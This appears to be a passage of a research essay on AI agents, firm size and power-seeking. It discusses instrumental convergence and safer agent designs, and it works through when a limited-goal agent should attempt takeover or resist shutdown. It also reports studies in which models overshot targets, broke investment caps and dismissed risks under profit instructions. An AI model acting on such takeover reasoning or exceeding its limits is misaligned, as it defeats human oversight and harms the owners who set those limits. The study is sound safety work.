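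AI's effect on firm size may also have a threshold. Hadfield and Koh describe a model in which firms can merge to combine their capabilities or split to separate them. In their model, as AI lowers the cost of keeping different capabilities in one firm and different markets come to need similar capabilities, the economy suddenly shifts from many specialists to a few large firms that operate in many industries. If that is right, several years with little change in firm size would not be very reassuring.

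Patel does not go so far as to predict that one firm will do everything. A firm can plan efficiently, but it needs profits and losses from outside to judge whether its plans are good, and a very large firm risks losing that signal.

### What has happened to firms so far

American legal work is a good place to look for changes because companies can either employ lawyers or hire a firm. Zhang and colleagues, who work for the AI company micro1, found that 28.7 percent of privately employed lawyers worked outside the legal industry in 2019 and 29.0 percent in 2024. This is no clear sign that companies have moved legal work in-house, though employment figures might not show such a move if the same lawyers now do more. Demand is growing faster at cheaper firms than at the largest ones, so work does seem to be moving between outside suppliers, but much of that shift began before generative AI.

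Individuals have changed more. For nearly two decades, someone represented themselves in between 9.5 and 12.1 percent of federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' petitions. That share reached 16.8 percent in the 2025 fiscal year. These people might otherwise have hired a law firm, although some would not have gone to court at all.

New businesses show a similar split between what one person can start and what succeeds. *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (Kim, Kang and Song, 2026) examines 160,143 launches on Product Hunt, a website where people present new software. Launches by one person and by teams both rose after the release of ChatGPT, but by 2025 solo launches had grown nearly 90 percent more than team launches. Many of the new solo products received no update within a year, and teams increased their share of the highest-ranked products. A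 launch is not necessarily a company, so this is better evidence about who tries to launch products than about the size of firms.

Company records show a much smaller change. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) found that in places more exposed to AI, the average number of executives at new firms fell by about 0.8 percent after ChatGPT appeared, from roughly two. Nearly all of the drop was among small firms.

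*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found no large-scale fall in employment among the largest American companies up to 2025. The technology companies that used AI most had far more employees than other technology companies, while in other industries AI use had little connection with size. This doesn't show that AI made the technology companies grow, because large ones have more money to spend on it and many hired heavily during the pandemic for other reasons.

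Existing managers also seem to help firms adopt AI. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) found that firms whose work suited AI were more likely to use it if they had more managerial capacity, and *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), which uses data from OpenAI's product for businesses, links early adoption to earlier investment in organizational capabilities. A firm short of managers may therefore be slow to adopt the technology that could replace them. *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (2025), a survey of 204 people in software, found the lowest use, 63 percent, in organizations with at most ten people. But use did not rise steadily with size, since it was 88 percent in organizations with 251 to 2,500 employees and 77 percent in larger ones.

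Most of these figures end in 2024 or 2025, before one engineer could supervise a project like the Bun port, so they are weak evidence against large changes later.

### What data would settle the matter

Counting employees will not be enough to measure an organization's size. IMD's *Beware of the billion dollar business with zero employees* notes that the delivery company DoorDash has 23,700 employees and eight million drivers who are not employees and whom software hires, pays and dismisses. DoorDash is a fairly large company by headcount, but it coordinates more people than any employer in the census.

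A better measure is value added, which is a firm's sales minus what it buys from other firms. If a company has $10 million in sales and buys $4 million of parts and services, its value added is $6 million, or 60 percent of sales. If AI mainly makes managing cheaper, firms should do more for themselves, and both value added and its share of sales should rise. If AI mainly makes buying from other firms cheaper, the share should fall, even at firms whose sales are growing. Researchers would need these figures for companies including their subsidiaries, along with the computing power each company controls. They would also need to compare work that is easy to check with work that isn't, since work that is easy to check should change sooner.

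Even then, a firm could stay the same size because its owner is content or because some other obstacle is holding the owner back. An experiment like the one in the Indian textile plants could help distinguish these explanations. Researchers could randomly assign owners either an AI manager capable of running a second factory or an agent that only finds and supervises suppliers. If management time and trust had been the limit, owners in the first group should open more plants than those in the second, and the number of brothers they have should no longer predict how many plants they open.

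## Whether an AI agent with a limited goal would limit its own resources

If AI managers remove the limits that time and distrust place on firms, an organization's size will depend more on its goals. Giving AI agents limited goals, such as earning $130,000 a year or keeping forty beds open, is an obvious precaution, but researchers disagree about how much this would help, because an agent with a limited goal might still find endless uses for money and computers.

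### What corporations show

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, tested the usual argument for existential risk from AI ("x-risk") by applying it to corporations. Corporations pursue goals, because firms that do tend to prosper. Nobody knows how to give a corporation exactly the goals society would choose, and one that cared only about revenue would have reason to control anything that affects revenue. Corporations are also far more capable than any individual. If the argument were sound, we would expect them to take control of the future away from people. Corporations do seek power and cause harm, but hardly anyone thinks they threaten human survival, so Grace thinks the argument proves too much.

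Grace also considers the replies that corporations are easier to rein in because they consist of people, and that they may not be clever or coherent enough to take over. She answers that anyone who relies on these differences has to include them in the argument about AI and show that they distinguish AI systems from corporations.

The reply about people is fairly strong, because employees who think their firm is doing something monstrous can refuse, resign or call a journalist. A firm that replaces them with copies of one agent loses that check. Courts, regulators and competitors also restrain corporations, but only while they are stronger than the firm. The East India Company, a trading company with its own army, came to rule much of India before the British government took over its territory in 1858.

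Limited ability may matter as much as a limited goal. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models an agent that maximizes an imperfect description of what people want. If the agent is capable enough, it makes things much worse than they are now, unless the description contains an astronomical amount of information. If its abilities are limited enough, there is always some imperfect description that would lead it to improve on the present. Similarly, a corporation with a crude goal like revenue may be useful because it isn't capable enough to do the most harmful things that would increase revenue.

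The history of corporations is therefore better evidence that people can restrain powerful organizations than that such organizations would restrain themselves.

### Why a finite target can call for more

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for instrumental convergence in 2008, four years before Bostrom defined it. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) notes that Omohundro called self-protection a "drive" of goal-directed systems, while Bostrom presented it as a means to other ends. The argument for instrumental convergence also applies to limited goals, because no plan is certain to work.

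An agent with a limited goal may still have reason to acquire more resources, because they can make success more likely. Suppose its only goal is to have 100 machine parts in a warehouse on Friday. It has no use for a 101st part, but if its current plan has a 99 percent chance of success, a second supplier would raise that to 99.9 percent, and a third to 99.99. Each additional supplier would add a tenth as much as the one before, so there would always be some gain from adding another. Once the parts arrive, the agent could improve its chances further by recounting them, guarding the warehouse, and preventing anyone from switching it off before Friday. The hospital trustees had a similar reason to keep saving.

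The agent will stop adding safeguards if more safety means giving up something else it values. Say success is worth 1 to the agent and each extra supplier costs 0.001. A second supplier raises the chance of success by 0.009, so it is worth having, but a third raises it by only 0.0009. If suppliers cost a tenth as much, the agent would still add just one more. So even a very small cost can stop the agent when each purchase removes most of the remaining risk.

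The cost of resources limits an agent less when each added resource improves safety slowly. If n suppliers reduce the chance of failure to 1 percent divided by n, and each supplier costs c, the agent minimizes 0.01/n + cn. The best number of suppliers is √(0.01/c), which is 10 at a cost of 0.0001 and 100 at a cost of 0.000001. In this case, an agent with a small, fixed target uses many resources when they are cheap.

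### How much power an easily satisfied agent wants

Tarsney treats power as the range of outcomes, and of probabilities of outcomes, that an agent can bring about. To represent ignorance about an agent's goals, he treats them as picked at random. If one situation lets the agent do everything it could do in another, and more, the agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first situation widens the agent's options in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, almost every possible agent will prefer it.

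Most real choices involve giving up one ability to gain another, and Tarsney proved that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict them all. Suppose an agent faces ten possible outcomes. It can either rule out one, leaving the other nine equally likely, or raise the chance of one to 25 percent, leaving the others at about 8 percent each.

An agent that would be happy with any of the ten outcomes but one should rule out the bad one, because it is then certain to be happy, while the other power would leave it with a 92 percent chance. An agent that wants only one of the ten should use the other power, which gives it a 25 percent chance of getting that outcome, compared with 11 percent if it ruled one out. An agent with a modest target resembles the first agent, so we should expect it to look mainly for protection.

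Tarsney thinks the usefulness of power predicts an agent's behaviour better when the agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, because near-absolute power includes nearly every lesser kind. Even then, he says, the agent may not be tempted if its prospects are already very good or if it would have to give up too much to try. Grace similarly says that controlling the universe would help her find a good romance, but it would take so many resources and be so difficult that the idea is laughable. Whether it would also be laughable for an AI agent depends on how hard the attempt would be.

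Suppose that taking control of its surroundings would raise an agent's chance of achieving its goal to 99.9 percent, while a failed attempt would get it shut down with no chance of success. An agent that already has a 99 percent chance should try only if the attempt is more than 99.1 percent likely to work. An agent whose goal is so ambitious that it has only a 1 percent chance of achieving it should try even if the attempt is only slightly more than 1 percent likely to work.

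A limited goal can make an agent very cautious about taking risks to gain power, although the agent would still accept power it could gain easily and safely. This caution depends on how likely the agent is to achieve its goal without a takeover. If that chance is only 50 percent because its owners may switch it off first, the agent should attempt a takeover that has just over a 50 percent chance of working. The managers who won lawsuits behaved a little like this when they bought other companies because they feared a raider. Threatening to shut down an agent with a limited goal could therefore remove its main reason for staying within its limits.

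### From useful to catastrophic

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) distinguishes three claims that people often conflate. The first is that resources would help agents achieve a wide range of goals, and the second is that a wide range of agents would pursue those resources. The worry about AI requires the third and strongest claim, that many agents would pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

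Thorstad says money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. An agent with several values might likewise choose not to take a resource it knows would be useful.

This doesn't contradict Tarsney's mathematics, since an agent could rank outcomes in which it robs a bank very low. Tarsney also accepts that an agent might dislike seeking power for its own sake, but he thinks that if we know nothing about its goals, we should consider this dislike no more likely than an attraction to power. He doesn't claim that real AI systems will have anything like random goals. The disagreement is therefore partly about how training will affect an agent's goals, which we can't settle with mathematics or analogies with firms.

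Thorstad also criticizes a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In their model, an agent moves between states that carry different rewards. An agent that switches off can't reach any other state, so under most ways of assigning rewards, an agent does better by staying on. Thorstad replaces the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. By the same reasoning, most agents should go there. If that seems absurd because the sheep-counting states are so similar, then the number of states an agent can reach doesn't reliably predict what it will do.

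This is a good objection to predicting behaviour by counting options, but it is weaker against the argument about suppliers, which requires only a definite target and some doubt about reaching it.

Thorstad offers a little evidence that language models have competing values. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused, saying it would not create unnecessary harm. The answer shows that the model can recognize an unacceptable means when asked about it, but is much weaker evidence of how an agent would behave after weeks of work on a difficult goal.

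Simpler systems have learned to value means for their own sake. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. When they put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad doubts that a system trained on most of human knowledge would make this kind of mistake. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) is more pessimistic. It argues that developers shouldn't assume a model pursues the objective they trained it on, because training is never exact and the objective only roughly captures what they want. If that is right, training an agent on a finite goal doesn't guarantee that the goal it learns will be finite.

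### Designs for an agent that stops

Even if developers could choose an agent's goal exactly, they would still have to decide how it should pursue that goal. The simplest idea is to cap its score. An agent that gets one point for each part it makes, up to 100, gains nothing from making a 101st. But it still maximizes its expected score, so it will keep using resources to make it more likely that it has reached 100, for as long as it can easily do so.

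A satisficer doesn't have this problem, because it stops once its chances are good enough. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) tests a simple rule of this kind, which picks actions at random until one is good enough on average. The designer has to choose the threshold for "good enough" carefully. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) shows that a related learning rule never settles down if this threshold, called the aspiration level, is too high. Satisficing also doesn't limit what an acceptable action may involve. If the first adequate plan the agent finds is to take over the parts factory, it has no reason to look for a less drastic one.

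Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, raised the further worry that a satisficer able to rewrite itself might become a maximizer. His example is an agent that is content once it expects nine paperclips, for instance because it is 90 percent sure it has made ten. A maximizer in the same position would make at least as many paperclips on average, so becoming one could be an easy way for the agent to reach its target.

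A reader gave a game-show example in which a satisficer has a reason to become a maximizer. A coin toss decides whether the agent gets eight paperclips or goes on to the next round, where the host offers nine and then, if the agent declines, ten. A satisficer with a target of nine would accept the nine, so before the toss it expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below its target. If it became a maximizer, it would hold out for ten and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, enough to meet the target.

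The example works because the satisficer judges each offer separately. If it could commit to a whole plan before the toss, it would plan to turn down the nine and wouldn't need to rewrite itself. Armstrong's argument also applies only when the agent would otherwise miss its target. A satisficer that expects to reach the target anyway is allowed to become a maximizer but gains nothing by it, so whether it does depends on how it chooses among acceptable plans.

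Another reader objected that the problem disappears if the agent values ten paperclips no more than nine. Armstrong replied that such an agent is a maximizer with a cap on its utility. It therefore has the same reason as any other capped maximizer to keep increasing its certainty that it has reached the cap.

A satisficer could also cause trouble by building a helper. One reader thought the real danger was a helper that gathers resources to meet the satisficer's target and then keeps gathering them unsupervised. Similarly, a contented plumber who hires an ambitious manager to guarantee $130,000 a year could end up owning a chain of plumbing businesses.

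The agent's behavior also depends on exactly what the designer caps. Armstrong's satisficer evaluates plans by min(E[paperclips], 9), where E is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. A one-in-a-million chance of ten million paperclips has an average of ten, so the gamble would meet this agent's goal even though it would almost certainly produce nothing. An agent that uses E[min(paperclips, 9)] counts at most nine paperclips in each outcome, so it would assign the same gamble almost no value.

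Jessica Taylor's quantilizer (2016) limits how far an agent departs from ordinary behaviour. The designer starts with the actions a person might take in the agent's position and how likely each one is. The agent ranks these actions by how well they serve its goal and chooses at random from the best fraction q. If ordinary actions cause $50 of harm on average and q is a tenth, the agent's actions cause at most $500 on average. The average reaches $500 if every harmful action is in the best tenth, because choosing only from that tenth makes each action in it ten times as likely. In general, the agent's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of ordinary actions.

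This guarantee depends on which people the agent imitates. A quantilizer based on plumbers would usually stay small, while one based on the executives of a retail chain would open shops. The guarantee also weakens if the agent chooses each step separately. If q is 0.1, ten such choices could make a particular sequence of actions up to ten billion times as likely as it is among the people it imitates. Choosing a whole plan at once avoids this but requires a good model of the plans people make.

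A designer could instead make extra resources worth less and less to the agent. Suppose x units are worth x/(x + 1), so that 9 units are worth 0.9 and 99 are worth 0.99. No finite amount fully satisfies this agent, but it has little reason to take risks. With 9 units, it would bet them all on unlimited wealth only if its chance of winning were above 90 percent.

The table compares these designs using a simple example. With one machine, an agent has a 99 percent chance of making 100 units and a 1 percent chance of making none. A second machine would double its output and raise the chance of making at least 100 units to 99.9 percent.

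| How the agent chooses | Second machine, free and safe | Second machine, with a 2% risk of shutdown | 10% chance of a million units, otherwise none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes expected units | Takes it | Takes it | Takes it |
| Maximizes a score capped at 100 units | Takes it | Refuses | Refuses |
| Accepts any plan with a 95% chance of 100 units | Acceptable | Acceptable | Refuses |
| Accepts any plan that yields 95 units on average | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
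| Samples from the best tenth of what people do | At most ten times as often as people | At most ten times as often as people | At most ten times as often as people |
| Values x units at x/(x + 1) | Takes it | Refuses | Refuses |

"Acceptable" means that the agent would settle for the plan if it found that plan first. A satisficer that already has one working machine won't look for another. But it may accept a risk of shutdown that an agent with a capped score would refuse, because the capped score makes that agent seek more protection.

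*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) develops a design that can limit resources directly. The user sets acceptable ranges for several totals, such as parts made, electricity used and money held. The agent looks for a plan whose expected totals fall within those ranges, and chooses between suitable plans by criteria such as safety. It never combines the totals into one score, so it has no single number to maximize. A hospital could use the same method to limit both its beds and its savings.

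But the ranges apply to averages, so an agent that should hold $100 could hold nothing half the time and $200 the other half, unless another criterion rules this out. The method also needs an explicit model of the agent's surroundings, which would be hard to provide for an agent running a business.

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) uses satisficing for only part of a language model's goal. It makes the model's answers as helpful as possible while keeping another quality, such as harmlessness, above a threshold. On a harmlessness scale from −36 to 0, GPT-4 judged over 90 percent of answers scoring at least −12 to be harmless, so raising the score much further seemed unnecessary. Baumol's manager similarly accepted enough profit and then maximized sales. A method like this would limit an agent's resources only if the designer also set a limit on resource use.

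*Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) presents a small model that can reject every option it is given. The model scores each option on several goals and refuses them all if every option falls below a fixed minimum on at least one goal. In one set of security tests, it correctly refused all 80 groups of unacceptable options. In another set, where the researchers changed the minimums, it got only 24 of 48 pairs of cases right.

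The model follows the economist Reinhard Selten's theory of aspirations, so it raises its target by a step when an option allows it to do better, much as successful owners do. The target stops rising when it reaches the top of the model's scale. A target measured in money could keep rising unless somebody set a maximum.

### Language models with a target to hold

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models can hold a quantity near a target. They ran each test ten times on each of two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, with 100 steps per run. In the simplest test, a level drifted at random, and the model could add to it but not reduce it. The model earned a point for each unit it added. If the level was more than 10 units from its target, the model lost ten points for every unit of the gap.

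Both models mostly succeeded with one level, and could wait when it was too high. They did much worse with two independent levels, each with a target of 100. In one run, GPT-4o mini held both near their targets for 41 steps, then kept adding to one, which finished 227 above its target. In another run, it added 15 units to one level, then 20, 25, 30 and so on, with few interruptions, until it was adding 325 at a time. That level finished 10,978 above its target, while the other finished 3 above.

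The model was not overshooting to earn more points, since adding 325 units earned it 325 points when the gap was losing it nearly 110,000 points a step. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may start copying their own recent actions, or may fall back on maximizing when they lose track of the task, but they don't claim to know the cause. A sequence like 15, 20, 25, 30 looks to me more like a pattern the model was continuing than a plan to get more of something.

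A further test had no upper target. The models had to divide up to ten units a step between two goals, with diminishing returns on each and a penalty for imbalance. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku began to favour one goal within a few steps and gave it everything from the eleventh step, finishing with totals of 1,076 and 154. Telling the models to balance the goals helped, but in one run with this hint GPT-4o mini still finished with 1,105 and 125. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, an account of the same work by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, reports that models usually don't recover once this runaway behaviour starts.

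These results are hard to generalize from. Both models date from 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated the tests on newer ones. Pihlakas and Kuriakose also published selected examples instead of overall failure rates, so we can't tell from their paper how common the worst runs were.

An agent can also fail at a long task without expanding. Pihlakas and colleagues cite *Vending-Bench*, a test in which models run a simulated vending machine business. Every model had some runs that failed because it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in strange loops. They also cite a study of simulated slot machines in which models went bankrupt much more often when they could choose their target amounts and bet sizes. This is a reason to be wary of letting an agent decide how much is enough, though the study's summary doesn't separate the effect of choosing targets from that of choosing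 bet sizes.

Newer and much more capable agents have also overstepped. In August 2026, METR reported that agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had gone far beyond their narrow task.

The BioBlue tests don't settle the argument about insurance, because overshooting never made a model more likely to reach its target. A model could pass all of them and still gather resources when doing so would make success a little more certain.

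### Which human restraints carry over

People who run organizations have competing values, dislike extra work and fear the law, all of which can keep them from expanding. Each of these restraints has some counterpart in an AI agent. Researchers could test how strong each counterpart is by changing one condition at a time, as in the example of the three plumbers who all had the same number of staff.

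Of the restraints on organizations, competing values carry over most directly to AI agents, if training instils them. To test for this restraint, researchers could give an agent a task that it already expects to complete, then offer it resources that would raise its chance of success from 99 to 99.9 percent but harm another person. They could gradually increase the harm until the agent declines. They would also have to vary whether the agent believes that anyone will find out. They should repeat the offer after hundreds of steps, since the models in BioBlue often handled their task well at first.

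Agents don't get tired, so they need some other reason to limit their effort. A developer could count computing time against an agent's score, and the agent would stop when added safety was worth less than the computing time it required. But computing may get cheaper, while a plumber's free time doesn't become less valuable. In the example where suppliers reduced risk slowly, a hundredfold fall in cost made the agent want ten times as many suppliers. Researchers could lower the price of computing and see whether an agent buys more. A satisficer with an adequate plan wouldn't, but an agent with a capped score would.

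The law restrains AI agents less than it restrains people, because an agent usually has no property to lose and cannot go to prison. Its owner can be fined, but this restrains the agent only if the agent cares about its owner or the owner controls it. An agent's lack of legal rights may also restrain it, since, as Grace points out, AI systems that receive no wages and cannot own property would find it harder to build up power.

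Even a small risk of being shut down could deter an agent with a limited goal if the agent is already likely to succeed. If breaking the law would raise its chance of success from 99 to 99.9 percent, a 1 percent risk of being caught and shut down would outweigh that gain. But if its chance were only 50 percent without the crime and still 99.9 percent with it, the agent should accept a risk of almost 50 percent. Tests of deterrence should therefore include agents that are likely to fail as well as agents that are doing well.

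People also have limited time horizons, because they retire and few plan a century ahead. In Grace's example, a person who cares most about winning a timed chess game has no reason to spend the game accumulating money to invest in better chess-playing. Similarly, an agent that needs 100 parts by Friday has little use for a factory that will take a year to build. But if its goal is to have 100 parts in the warehouse every Friday from now on, the factory may be worth building. Researchers could give the same agent both versions of the task and compare how many resources it tries to acquire.

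## Whether competition among AI systems would favour those that expand

Suppose a developer builds an agent that gets its 100 parts by Friday and then does nothing more in the parts market. Such agents will become common only if people keep copying them or if the agents earn enough to pay for more copies. Developers choose which models to train, release and retire, and customers choose which ones to pay for. Organizations run by AI agents may also compete for money and computers, and those that win more can run more copies without anyone choosing them.

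Customers, developers and competition between businesses can favour different agents. A plumber who pays for computing time wants an agent that finishes the invoices and stops, while a developer who charges by usage earns more from one that keeps working. If agents run two plumbing businesses and only one reinvests its profit, that business will probably have more vans in ten years, whatever the developer and the customers prefer.

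A model can also become widely used without any copy of it gathering more resources than it needs. If a million small businesses used copies of an agent that doesn't seek to expand, the model would be a great commercial success even if none of those businesses grew.

### Wild and domestic selection

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) makes the best-known argument that competition will favour grasping AI systems. Natural selection requires that individuals differ, that later versions resemble earlier ones, and that some variants spread faster than others. AI agents meet all three conditions, and their generations may eventually last minutes instead of decades.

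Hendrycks imagines one company telling its agent never to break the law and another telling its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it does better whenever breaking the law would help, and other companies copy it. He expects the most successful agents to be "selfish", meaning they spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) similarly calls a trait selfish if it expands AIs' influence at the expense of humans. One careful developer can't prevent this, because less careful developers will build agents that outcompete its own.

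Hendrycks relies on a result called the Price equation. When copies are faithful, it reduces to

change in a trait's average = Cov(w, z)/w̄,

where z measures the trait, w is the number of copies an agent leaves, and w̄ is the average of w. Suppose half of all agents expand without asking (z = 1) and half don't (z = 0). If expanders leave three copies each and the others two, the covariance is 0.25 and w̄ is 2.5, so the expanders' share rises from 50 to 60 percent. If customers dislike agents that expand, so that expanders leave two copies and the others three, the share falls to 40 percent.

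The equation doesn't require the covariance to be positive. Boudry and Friederich make essentially this reply to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?*. They accept that AI systems meet the minimal conditions for natural selection, but think Hendrycks shifts from this broad meaning to a narrower one, in which nobody directs the selection. Dogs also vary, inherit traits and leave different numbers of offspring, but people decide which dogs breed, and many breeds are meek and obedient as a result. So far people also decide which AI systems to release and copy, and they have reasons to weed out those that deceive them or grab resources.

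Boudry and Friederich accept that domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since people also bred fighting dogs, and an army might breed dangerous AI. They also discuss the objection that agents could hide their selfishness from the people selecting them. They reply that such an agent would already have to be selfish, so the objection assumes what it should explain. This is a fair reply to Hendrycks, but flawed training could make an agent selfish without any natural selection, and the agent could then hide its selfishness.

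Boudry and Friederich's best evidence that competition can reward good behaviour comes from aviation. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers want safety and regulators demand it. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate because it has so many uses and its makers understand its workings poorly.

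The comparison with breeding is convincing for developers, but less so for customers that compete with each other. A spaniel breeder doesn't go bankrupt because a neighbour's dogs are fiercer, but a retailer whose agent declines to open new shops may lose its customers to a chain whose agent opens hundreds. Competition would then force the retailer's owners to replace the agent or close, and in either case fewer copies of the restrained agent would remain.

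Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case, in which AI systems copy themselves without human supervision and compete for computing time and money. Such systems would "go feral", and selection could produce agents that resist being switched off. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry describes natural selection as a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures. He finds the argument from instrumental convergence weaker because it depends on contested assumptions about how thinking relates to motivation.

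### How quickly rivals can copy a good agent

In Dutta and Radner's exception, competition does select profit maximizers because anyone can immediately copy the best firm. This exception seems to fit AI well, since a customer can start renting the same model as a competitor within minutes.

But running many copies is expensive. OpenAI had roughly 10,000 agents working at once on a single mathematics problem in September 2026, as Lo and Zhao (2026) mention in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. Few organizations have enough computers for that. Developers can also keep their best models secret or forbid copying in their licences, though secrecy works only until somebody leaks a model's files or builds something as good.

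These delays let an owner stay small if they are content to. Suppose a firm's agent earns $2 million a year more than investors require. If rivals need five years to match it, the owner can give up as much as $10 million in total to stay small and still pay investors their usual return. That falls to $500,000 if rivals need only three months.

Boudry and Friederich point out that companies borrow freely from each other's products, especially when developers publish their models. They see this as a reason to doubt that AI will evolve in a truly Darwinian way, since improvements spread between lineages instead of passing only from parent to offspring. But borrowing also makes things harder for contented owners, because it shortens the time in which they earn more than they need.

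A firm is much harder to copy than its AI agent. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* summarizes research suggesting that because AI spreads quickly, a lasting advantage has to come from what a firm combines it with, such as its own data and routines. A pharmacy also needs a licence to dispense drugs, and a hospital needs a building. If everybody has the same agents, only owners who control something scarce that the agents need will be able to hold back from expanding without losing out to competitors.

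### Selection on a population of copies

Some restraint may survive even where expansion is usually an advantage, because copies of one agent can all fail at once. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models a population of copies, called a lineage. Each copy either completes its task or follows a rule of conduct that conflicts with the task. In each generation, the environment rewards one of these actions. Each copy that took that action leaves m copies, and the others leave none.

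If the environment rewards the task with probability p, and a share f of the copies choose the task, the lineage's long-run growth rate is

p ln(mf) + (1 − p) ln(m(1 − f)).

This is highest when p/f = (1 − p)/(1 − f), which means f = p. In their example, the environment rewards the task in 80 percent of generations, so the lineage grows fastest if 80 percent of its copies choose the task. The table adds the assumption that each successful copy leaves two more.

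| Share of copies choosing the task | Chance that a given copy succeeds | Lineage's long-run growth per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 80% | 68% | 21% |
| 95% | 77% | 5% |
| 99% | 79% | −21% |
| 100% | 80% | Dies out after 5 generations on average |

An individual copy does best by always choosing the task, but a lineage whose copies all do this dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct.

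The work of Brennan and colleagues can be applied to expansion, which they don't study, by treating expanding as the task and holding back as the conduct. If regulators shut down every expanding copy in one generation out of five, the fastest-growing lineage is the one in which a fifth of the copies hold back. Selection then preserves some restraint, though most copies still expand.

The result depends on all the copies facing the same conditions. If each copy had a separate 20 percent chance of meeting a regulator, a lineage that always expanded would grow 60 percent per generation, while one that held back a fifth of the time would grow only 36 percent. Withdrawing a whole model when its copies misbehave therefore gives a much stronger reason for restraint than fining the occasional user. The calculation also assumes that a copy either succeeds completely or leaves nothing, and that conditions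 in one generation don't depend on those in the last.

Brennan and colleagues also compare ways of designing an agent. If the designer gives the task and the rule fixed weights, a valuable enough task will always outweigh the rule, so an agent that normally declines to expand would expand if the profit were large enough. An agent that learns how often people reward each action avoids this problem, but further training can undo what it has learned.

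Suppose such an agent starts with no leaning either way and then meets a situation 100 times, with people rewarding restraint each time. Its developer then trains it in a test environment that rewards only the task. After n rounds of this training, the chance that it chooses the task is

(1 + n)/(102 + n).

That chance reaches 50% after 100 rounds, but someone who checks one decision per round will more likely than not see a violation within 12 rounds. If the agent gives recent experience more weight, so that each round moves it a tenth of the way towards the action just rewarded, the chance reaches 50% within 7 rounds, however long people rewarded restraint beforehand.

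So a developer could breed a restrained agent and then lose the restraint by training it to hit targets. Brennan and colleagues' experiments with small neural networks suggest that training targets and memory matter in this way, but they don't establish that the same is true of large language models.

### What agents do when told to make money

Customers usually ask an AI agent for profit or growth, and rarely for restraint. These words can change how a model judges a risk. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) had eight language models review documents for an invented manufacturer. Each document contained a worrying sign and a reassuring explanation from one of the company's experts. In one, safety incidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, but remained below the level at which the company had to report them.

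Telling the models that their main objective was to maximize profitability made them 6.8 percentage points more likely to accept the reassurance. With this instruction, they recommended informing the board in 60.5 percent of cases, compared with 74.4 percent without it. The models acknowledged the risk in their written reasoning in over 99 percent of cases, but with the profit instruction they more often used financial arguments to dismiss it.

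In a follow-up with four of the models, So tried other objectives. "Maximize growth" raised the rate of dismissal by 9.7 points and profit raised it by 8.3, but the gap between the two was too small to distinguish from chance. A safety-only objective had almost no effect. The study shows that an owner who asks for growth may hear less about its dangers, but it didn't test whether a growth instruction makes a model gather resources, because none of the models had a chance to expand anything.

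The models differed greatly, which supports Boudry and Friederich's argument. The profit instruction moved OpenAI's o4-mini and xAI's Grok 3 Mini by more than 15 points but had almost no effect on Claude Haiku 4.5. Developers can apparently produce models that resist such pressure, though customers still have to choose them.

A test with an actual limit on size gave more worrying results. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) put eight models in simulated economic jobs, including managing investments and setting wages. Some of the investment cases capped how much of a risky asset the agent could hold. When a user openly asked the agent to exceed the cap, all eight models refused every time. When the agent had a target for returns and nobody asked it to exceed the cap, two models did so in 92 and 94 percent of cases, and two others in more than 30 percent.

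A user who asks an agent to exceed a cap also reminds it of the cap, whereas an agent given only a target has to remember the cap while working on something else. Larger holdings did not have to be a goal in themselves for these agents, since holding more was a way to reach the target. Ling and colleagues also ran agents for 30 periods with rising targets and compared them with agents whose targets stayed fixed. Some agents that obeyed the rules at first began to break them as the targets rose. An owner who always wants 5 percent more than last year could therefore lead an agent to break its limits without telling it to ignore them.

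Tests in which agents run a whole business reveal less about restraint. Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) point out in *EconEvals* that the score in Vending-Bench, the simulated vending machine business, has no upper limit. An agent that stopped after making a comfortable profit would get a low score. Some early models did stop, but they did so because they got confused rather than because they had earned enough.

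In Anthropic's Project Vend in 2025, a version of Claude ran a small shop in the company's office and lost money. It sold some goods below cost and failed to take up an offer of $100 for drinks that cost about $15. This was incompetence, though it might have looked like a lack of greed from the accounts alone. Fish and colleagues found that newer models are generally better at buying, scheduling and pricing, so restraint of this kind probably won't last.

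None of these studies tells us whether a competent agent with a modest profit target would expand, hoard or stop after reaching it.

### When AI strategists stop exploring

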